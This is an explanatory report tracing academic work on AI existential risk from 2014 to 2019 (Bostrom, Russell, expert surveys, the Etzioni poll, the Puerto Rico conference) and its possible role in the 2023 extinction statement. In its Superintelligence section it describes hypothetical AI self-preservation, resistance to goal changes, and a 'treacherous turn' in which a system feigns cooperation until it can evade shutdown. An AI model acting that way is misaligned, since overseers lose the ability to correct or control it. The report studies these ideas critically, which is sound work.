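# Academic work on AI risk from 2014 to 2019 and its part in the 2023 change of expert opinion

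## AI risk before 2014 and the change of 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Around 2012 the idea had little standing among AI researchers. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012, and most seem to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). The AI researcher Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the whole idea "ludicrous." On 30 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,'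 Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

In the years between, academics wrote books and papers on AI risk, held conferences about it and founded institutes to study it. The best known are Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Puerto Rico conference and open letter (2015), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In this report, "the early academic work" means all of this activity, and "the 2023 shift" means the public endorsements by prominent researchers between about March and May 2023. It is an open question whether the early academic work was a precondition of the 2023 shift, meaning that without it the shift would not have happened, or would have been much smaller or later.

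Experts remained divided after the shift. The philosopher Huw Price observed in October 2023 that the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street while the editors of *Nature* were still dismissing it as "fearmongering". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) counted major figures on both sides. The change to explain is therefore fairly narrow. Some of the most senior people in the field voiced concerns about AI risk in public that few of their rank had voiced ten years before.

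### Basic concepts

In machine learning, a computer extracts the rules for a task from examples instead of having programmers write them. A neural network is a machine learning system made of simple connected units, and the computer adjusts the connections until the outputs fit the examples. The core ideas date from the 1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone then had. Around 2012, researchers had enough of both to train networks with many layers, which is called deep learning. Image recognition improved first, then play at Atari games and Go, as Burden recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023).

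Each of those systems did one job. A language model learns only to predict the next word in a text, but after training on a very large body of writing, a single model can summarise, answer questions, do arithmetic or write essays on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could use, at the end of 2022, and its stronger successor GPT-4 in March 2023.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People who worry about superintelligence mostly worry about failures of alignment, in which a machine could harm people without malice. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to produce IKEA furniture. The machine works out that it could produce vastly more by taking control of resources that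 people need to survive.

### Early warnings and the futurists

Concern about losing control of machines is as old as the computer. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, notes that Alan Turing warned people to expect "machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote about the problem of giving machines objectives in 1960. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credit him with stating clearly that people may start an optimisation process more intelligent than themselves, that they cannot predict what it will do with the objective they gave it, and that they may be unable to undo the result.

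In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

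Respected authors had set out the core of the case by the mid-1960s, but no research programme followed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie took in 1972. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie reported no further detail, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers had always dismissed the subject. Many of them seem to have accepted the possibility and gone on with their work.

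By the 1990s, the people who wrote about AI risk were mostly novelists and futurists. In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity" after which humanity might die out. Ray Kurzweil expected the same event in 2045 and looked forward to it. Burden relates that the cosmologist Martin Rees, who also wrote a book on catastrophic risks, placed both men at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. There was at least one exception among AI researchers. Stuart Russell's standard 1994 textbook ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?", according to *Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, an account of a later lecture.

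### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scientific society. Its president in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, so the group was close to the field's establishment. AAAI described their task as addressing the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI.

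One group considered the long-term fears, another the nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and a third the legal and ethical questions. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the parallel but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their research, while AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

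The panel was sceptical overall of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group on long-term fears also suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. In their interim report, Horvitz and Selman did not set out those reasons or answer Good's argument step by step. They did record a shared view that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Horvitz later built on the exercise, and in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) he traced that long-running study of AI's effects back to the panel.

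About five years later, in the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He then reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The main reason he gave was that, after more than fifty years, machine perception was starting to work.

### Outside the universities, and a first foothold inside

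The outsiders Selman had in mind would have included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build a benevolent self-improving AI, but its aim shifted to preventing the harm that a badly designed one could do. The *Timeline of AI safety* closely ties AI safety work in those years to transhumanism, the movement for extending human abilities through technology.

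In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2011) put the institute's spending at about $500,000 a year, half of it from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff said they wanted academic publications partly to improve their prestige. Karnofsky accepted that a badly designed AI was an existential risk, but he saw few impressive achievements by the institute and noted that famous people who should have been well placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. The staff pointed to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal without finding one.

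A year later, Karnofsky (2012) objected to the substance of the institute's case. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute had simply assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to maximise some quantity. He thought it might just as well be a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the distinction. Part of the trouble was that almost all of the discussion took place in forums, mailing lists and private conversation, according to the post *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, so a sceptical professor who wanted to check the case would have had to look there.

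Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and Rees announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Price had met Tallinn in a Copenhagen taxi, where Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was less pessimistic and claimed no great expertise, but he thought he could contribute academic standing. He said in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* that the aim was to push the matter "forward in the respectable scientific community", and the University of Cambridge quoted his hope of giving it "academic respectability". He also conceded, in remarks that Gizmodo reprinted, that it "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern".

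### What researchers thought in 2012 and 2013

To find out how widespread the concern was, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (Later surveys use the term more strictly, for machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.) Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point and divided 100 points of probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The last two columns show the average probability each group gave to the two worst outcomes.

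| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
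| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

Respondents gave the two worst outcomes a combined probability of 31%, which Müller and Bostrom rounded to about one in three in their abstract. The figure depends heavily on who answered. Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences organised by one or both of them, and those people were much gloomier than the technical researchers. Among the most cited authors, the figure was 21%.

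Even that number comes from only 29 people, and the other 71 may have had reasons for not replying. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, got three answers, and admitted that this was too small a sample for confident judgment. The respondents did not think the matter urgent. The most cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050.

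Even with those reservations, the 8% at the bottom of the table is surprising. It is the average probability of an existential catastrophe given anonymously by technical researchers who would hardly have called themselves worried about AI, at a time when their field's public position was the AAAI panel's. A few high answers could account for much of an average over 29 people, but the result suggests that researchers' public silence was a poor guide to their private opinions.

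### Three ways the early work could have mattered, and a rival

The academic work of 2014 to 2019 may have supplied arguments. Researchers who had never thought the problem through could read Bostrom or Russell and change their minds. But Wiener and Good had made the central points decades earlier, and a researcher alarmed by GPT-4 might have quickly worked them out again. This explanation therefore needs evidence that people learned something from the later work that they would not have found for themselves.

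The early academic work may also have made it easier for experts to speak publicly about AI risk, as Price had hoped at Cambridge. The difficulty remained in 2023. The preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and says the statement is partly meant to show how many experts share them. A professor who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% has little reason to say so if colleagues will dismiss it as science fiction, but has more reason once a well-known textbook author has raised the same concern. ChatGPT could have had the same effect, though, because a worry about capable machines sounds less odd when many people have used one. Only if experts began to speak more freely before the end of 2022 would the change be clear evidence that the early academic work helped.

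Alternatively, the early academic work may have mattered mainly for the people and organisations it produced. On this account, it need not have changed any senior researcher's mind. It trained and paid people who could draft a statement, knew whom to write to and had the time to collect signatures when minds changed for other reasons.

The rival explanation is that capable language models would have changed minds anyway. In *Large Language Model Safety*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the older concerns as largely speculative because no highly capable systems existed. A researcher who expects human-level AI in a hundred years has little reason to worry about it now. A shorter timeline, meaning an earlier estimate of when AI will match humans at nearly all tasks, gives that researcher a reason to worry. Before deep learning took off in 2012, for example, Krueger did not expect human-level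 AI in his lifetime.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the evidence.

| Explanation | In surveys | In personal accounts | In the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Concern rises after 2014, most among those who know the literature, even where timelines stay put | Researchers name a book, paper or talk and use its concepts | A gradual rise, well under way before ChatGPT |
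| Reputation | Anonymous answers show more concern than public statements do | Researchers recall holding back, or relief when a respected colleague spoke | Endorsements come in bursts; private opinion moves slowly |
| People and organisations | Little trace | Signatories mention an approach from someone long active on AI risk | Statements follow a trigger within weeks, from organisers with roots in the early academic work |
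| Capable language models | Timelines shorten first and concern follows, whether or not people know the literature | Researchers describe what ChatGPT or GPT-4 could do | Little movement for years, then a sharp turn after late 2022 |

Timing is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for the years before 2020, because deep learning and the early academic work developed at the same time. A rise in concern between 2014 and 2019 would fit both the first row of the table and Selman's account that researchers changed their minds because machines had begun to see and hear. Burden credits both the publicity around *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning with drawing talent and money into the field, and does not try to separate their effects.

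ChatGPT may have triggered the 2023 shift, but the shift may also have depended on arguments, respectability and organisers that were already in place. The claim that the early academic work was a precondition is doubtful only if the models would have changed expert opinion by themselves. The best evidence for that would come from researchers who had ignored or rejected the literature until 2023 and then changed their minds.

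## 2014: Bostrom's Superintelligence and its reception

In 2014 Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which argues that AI could end humanity. According to *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile, Bostrom had been writing a more general book on existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he gave it its own book.

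Few of the ideas in *Superintelligence* were new. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky had written for years about the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. But the arguments were scattered across conference papers, edited volumes, journalism and forum posts. Bostrom organized them in the style of analytic philosophy, and a university press published the book. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of resembling them. He also acknowledged that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

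### The argument, step by step

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable about a flock of sparrows that decides to raise an owl as a protector and adviser. Finding an owl's egg looks so hard that the sparrows put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. The rest of the book is about how a superintelligence might be built and how it might be controlled.

Bostrom saw several routes to superintelligence. Engineers could write an AI, or scan a human brain in fine detail and run it as software at high speed. Genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines might also produce it. Bostrom thought AI the most plausible route, because engineers can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processors, which is hard to do with a brain. He thought human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance"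 of arriving by mid-century and might come much sooner or much later, as Brundage noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review in the journal *Futures*.

He then asks how fast a machine would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, a passage he calls the takeoff. He analyses it with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human developers. Beyond a "crossover point" the system does most of the work on itself, so each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel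 out and growth is linear. Bostrom could not exclude a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or moderate one quite possible. In that case, a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to impose its system's goals on the world.

He also warned that AI's progress towards human-level intelligence might look unremarkable. A village idiot and Einstein have almost identical brains, though the gap between them seems enormous to people. Researchers might work for decades to bring AI from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, without causing any alarm, and by then be one step from something far beyond Einstein.

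According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee decent values. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. A machine as intelligent as Einstein could, without contradiction, devote itself to counting blades of grass.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so very different machines would have reason to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine whose final goal is to count grass would stop counting if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent either, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people.

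Together the two theses explain why Bostrom thought catastrophe was the default outcome. A machine would do what its makers asked for, which might differ badly from what they wanted. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined that an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy would "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom gave a real, small-scale example. Eurisko, a program from 1981, taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged vessels.

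Bostrom argues that developers could not rely on tests of a weak system to decide whether it was safe to release, because a system with bad goals would also pass them. While it was weak, such a system would have reason to cooperate, since its developers would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved. It would therefore behave well, and better as it grew more capable, until it was strong enough that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the point at which it stops cooperating the treacherous turn.

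That leaves what Bostrom calls the control problem, making sure that a superintelligence does what people want. Developers could limit what the system can do, for example by building an "oracle" that only answers questions, or they could try to shape its goals. Bostrom found problems with most of the simple ideas. Even an oracle might contain processes that pursue goals. He suggested to Khatchadourian that an oracle asked whether a DeLorean car could become a time machine might get hold of a DeLorean to find out. He expected the control problem to take longer to solve than AI itself, so he wanted people to start early. He also proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, though Brundage complained that he said little about which technologies or how.

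### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument assumes that good goals are hard to specify or instil, and that a machine would become powerful before anyone corrected a mistake in its goals. It does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious, or superintelligence to be near. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the argument in two steps: the machine resists correction because of instrumental convergence, and it defeats its human opponents because of an intelligence explosion, without which it might resist and lose.

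Most of the early technical objections were to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, which depends on many separate modules. He concluded that one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world, because there is no single place to improve intelligence. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, looked for a strong link between the money spent on a technology and its later rate of progress, and found surprisingly little evidence of one. If extra effort produces little extra progress, there need not be a surge at the crossover point, when an AI's improvement starts to come mainly from its own work.

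Yoshua Bengio's objection, which Brundage quotes from a *Popular Science* article of January 2015, was about recalcitrance. Bengio suspected that AI research might one day meet "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, and go no further. He called this a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. In these remarks he questioned whether there would be a superintelligence, but did not say that one would be safe. Eight years later he was one of the first signatories of the statement on extinction.

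These objections weaken the case but do not refute it. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice failures and to build rival systems that could check a dangerous one. But the treacherous turn would still make some failures hard to notice, and many capable machines with slightly wrong goals could also be dangerous. Brundage seems right that Bostrom showed an intelligence explosion was worth serious study but did not settle whether it would happen.

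Other critics disputed the book's claims about goals. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring near-omnipotence, and he denied that ethical behaviour was an especially hard problem for AI. He suggested that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could read the biographies of admirable people, and that its makers could tell it to do nothing that most of those people would have seriously disapproved of. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

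A defender of Bostrom can agree with Davis that the machine would understand ethics perfectly well. Orthogonality implies that a machine can understand a value without pursuing it, and the difficulty is to make the machine pursue it. But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, and doesn't establish how often a serious attempt to build a well-meaning machine would fail. Bostrom showed that several simple methods could go wrong, which is some evidence that the problem is hard, but in 2014 there was no advanced system to test them on. A reader's estimate of the danger therefore depended largely on a judgement about future engineering, and AI researchers could reasonably think they were better placed than a philosopher to make it.

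### Stuart Russell's case

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had already reached a similar conclusion. He recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that by 2013 he was convinced that the risk was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He first presented his ideas in public that November, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including universal death, universal immortality and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. If aliens gave notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, he said, there would be pandemonium, but the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

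In April 2014 Russell took the same points to a much larger public. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* had just opened, and he wrote about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In the *Independent*'s version, Hawking and colleagues' *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), they wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that little serious research on the problem was done outside four non-profit institutes. Moss (2014) pointed out on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of the four, the Cambridge centre that Price had helped to found. Russell writes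 that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to humanity.

*Superintelligence* therefore cannot have persuaded Russell, who had made up his mind before it came out. He already knew the literature Bostrom drew on, though, and may have been influenced by it. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook explained the intelligence explosion and cited both Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, an early writer on instrumental goals. One reader was struck that an "entirely respectable and mainstream researcher" now held something close to the view of Yudkowsky's institute.

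Russell (2014) set out the technical core of his case in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to a debate on the website Edge in November 2014. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the solution very much. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

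Suppose, for example, that a system divides 100 hectares between wheat, *x*, and woodland, *y*, and its objective is to make *x* as large as possible. The total, *x* + *y*, cannot exceed 100, and neither variable can be negative. The solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. The system clears the woodland, though nobody told it to, because woodland competes with wheat for land and is missing from the objective. An omitted variable that competes for nothing may stay where it is, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often". The designers could add woodland to the objective, but the system might then use up the next thing they forgot, perhaps the water supply.

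AI researchers could check this reasoning against systems they used every day. Russell could begin his argument without assuming an intelligence explosion or a scheming machine. But to extend it from a ruined wood to a global catastrophe, he had to assume that the optimiser had great power over things outside its objective and that people couldn't stop it in time. His argument makes it easier to believe that an AI would have a bad goal, but adds little to what Bostrom had said about whether it would have that much power. Machine learning researchers later responded to a version of the argument in a 2016 survey.

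Russell also answered colleagues who thought the risk was remote. He pointed out that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and that within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story proves only that experts can be wrong about timing, but many AI researchers based their confidence on their own judgment of timing.

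### Fame outside the field

*Superintelligence* made the *New York Times* bestseller list. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Bill Gates praised it, and Stephen Hawking repeated its warning. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Hardly any of these admirers did AI research. Bostrom also spoke at Google and to a presidential commission in Washington. All this happened within about a year and a half.

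The publicity misrepresented Bostrom's argument. Brundage found that many opinion pieces tried to rebut Musk and Gates by listing the limitations of current AI, which Bostrom had never denied. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants in the Edge debate had probably not had time to read the book. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argues that safety might take several decades of research and coordination, so the work should start well in advance. It does not forecast that AI is near, and it rejects the idea that the danger is a machine that "wakes up" and wants to kill people.

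AI researchers often replied to the garbled version of the argument. Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain project and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to "sentience and consciousness" (Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). That may well have been true, but neither Bostrom nor Russell had relied on sentience. In his best-known comment, which was more relevant, Ng said he did not worry about dangerous AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. (Khatchadourian also quoted the line, without naming Ng.) Ng was conceding that there could be a problem one day but denying that anything useful could be done about it yet. Bostrom would reply that people may need decades to prepare for dangerous AI and may get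 little warning.

### Reception among AI researchers

Acceptance within AI came much more slowly. Brundage's review called the book "by far the best work on these issues to date", and he thought it had demolished the assumption that people could keep ignoring the risks. But he worked on science policy at Arizona State University and was writing in a futures studies journal. Davis, an AI researcher writing in an AI journal, was much less impressed.

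Khatchadourian, who talked to researchers on both sides of the debate in 2015, wrote that the people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in the field. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it "ridiculous" to discuss the risks when AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft said the debate was really about religion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex".

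Etzioni almost certainly knew of the problem. In 1994 he had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, according to the LessWrong forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, though that paper was not about superintelligence. He told Khatchadourian that he had once looked into the deeper questions and found them too remote to think about productively. He thought most of the disagreement was about time scale. In his view, no responsible person would predict anything like real AI within five to ten years, and most computer scientists would accept that it could arrive within a million. He did not rule out being wrong. "I am a scientist," he said. "Show me the evidence."

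In February 2016 Bostrom gave an invited talk at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University who was in the audience, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2016) that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. Some people complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open minds but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. Conitzer assumed that most people shrugged and went back to work.

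The objections in the hall were mainly about method. Etzioni got supportive laughs when he said the talk contained no data, though he quickly granted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking at once of all the ways to abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, and took it to mean both that some current fears would prove unfounded and that there must be risks nobody had yet noticed.

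Conitzer attributed the book's cool reception to the field's history. AI researchers had promised too much in earlier decades and lost funding and reputation when they failed to deliver. Some stopped using the term "AI" for their own work. Researchers won back respect by working on narrow problems with measurable results, and they learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. A researcher with this background could find a philosopher's book about superintelligence embarrassing without having found a mistake in it. Famous admirers and newspaper pictures of the Terminator would have made the embarrassment worse.

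The fame of *Superintelligence* may have worked against its acceptance. Khatchadourian observed that researchers found it difficult to take a middle position in public, partly because the book had helped to polarise the debate. He also thought Bostrom's ideas had gained some respectability by 2015, and he credited this to people with better scientific credentials, such as Martin Rees. Russell had more standing among AI researchers than either man, but he did not persuade the field at once. When CSER, the Cambridge risk centre, announced a lecture by him for May 2015, the summary acknowledged that some in the mainstream AI community dismissed the concerns. He would argue that the field needed a "fundamental reorientation".

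### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Both sides claimed to speak for the experts. Bostrom had used his surveys with Müller to show that many researchers expected human-level machine intelligence this century. Etzioni thought the surveys had asked the wrong people and arranged his own poll. In March 2016 AAAI sent it anonymously to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The poll had a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the design and results.

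Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within the next 10 years, six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92% of the respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", as BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported. *MIT Technology Review* published his article in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

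Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. He had inferred that the fellows saw no threat by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom also thought that the typical expert gave too little probability to late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man was worried about superintelligence, although both were. Three quarters of the fellows had expected it to arrive at some point, so the same results could have supported the opposite headline.

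Dafoe and Russell went back to Müller and Bostrom's survey for opinions about the danger itself. More than half of the highly cited researchers who replied had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. This was better evidence because the question was about risk, but only 29 of these researchers had replied. Neither survey could show what the whole field thought of Bostrom's argument.

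In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and wrote that "time will tell" on the details.

The poll is useful evidence about timelines. Most of these senior researchers, like Feigenbaum and Ng, thought superintelligence was a long way off, so they could set the risk aside without finding a flaw in the argument that an AI's goals could lead to catastrophe. Progress in AI could therefore change their minds, even if they never read Bostrom's book.

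### Leading researchers in 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton

Progress in AI was already having some effect on expert opinion. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would not be able to describe the content of an image for at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio attributed the captions to automatic associations without understanding, but allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had been on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, told Khatchadourian that 25 years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, but that he no longer did. Richard Sutton, a leading Canadian researcher, put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25% and the chance that it would never come at 10%. Mitchell and Sutton were talking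 about what machines could do or might soon do, and neither mentioned Bostrom's theses.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to develop deep learning and then worked at Google, gave the keynote address at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke. Khatchadourian heard the two men talking afterwards. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

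Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother, because biology has prepared the mother for it, but that there was otherwise "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom made much the same point when he compared humans with gorillas.

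It is unclear from the conversation whether Hinton got the idea from Bostrom, from someone else or from his own reflection. By 2015 he already accepted, and told a reporter, that a machine more intelligent than people would be hard to control. But he did not expect such a machine for at least 55 years, and he continued his research.

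## 2015: the Puerto Rico conference and open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 70 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a private conference on the future of AI. *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer, and the organisers wanted its admirers and critics, who had so far argued mostly in print, to meet in person. The meeting led to an open letter about AI research. Hinton and Bengio both signed it, eight years before they signed the statement on extinction.

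### The conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER organised the meeting, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both, funded it, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. FLI was less than a year old. Tallinn had started it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark.

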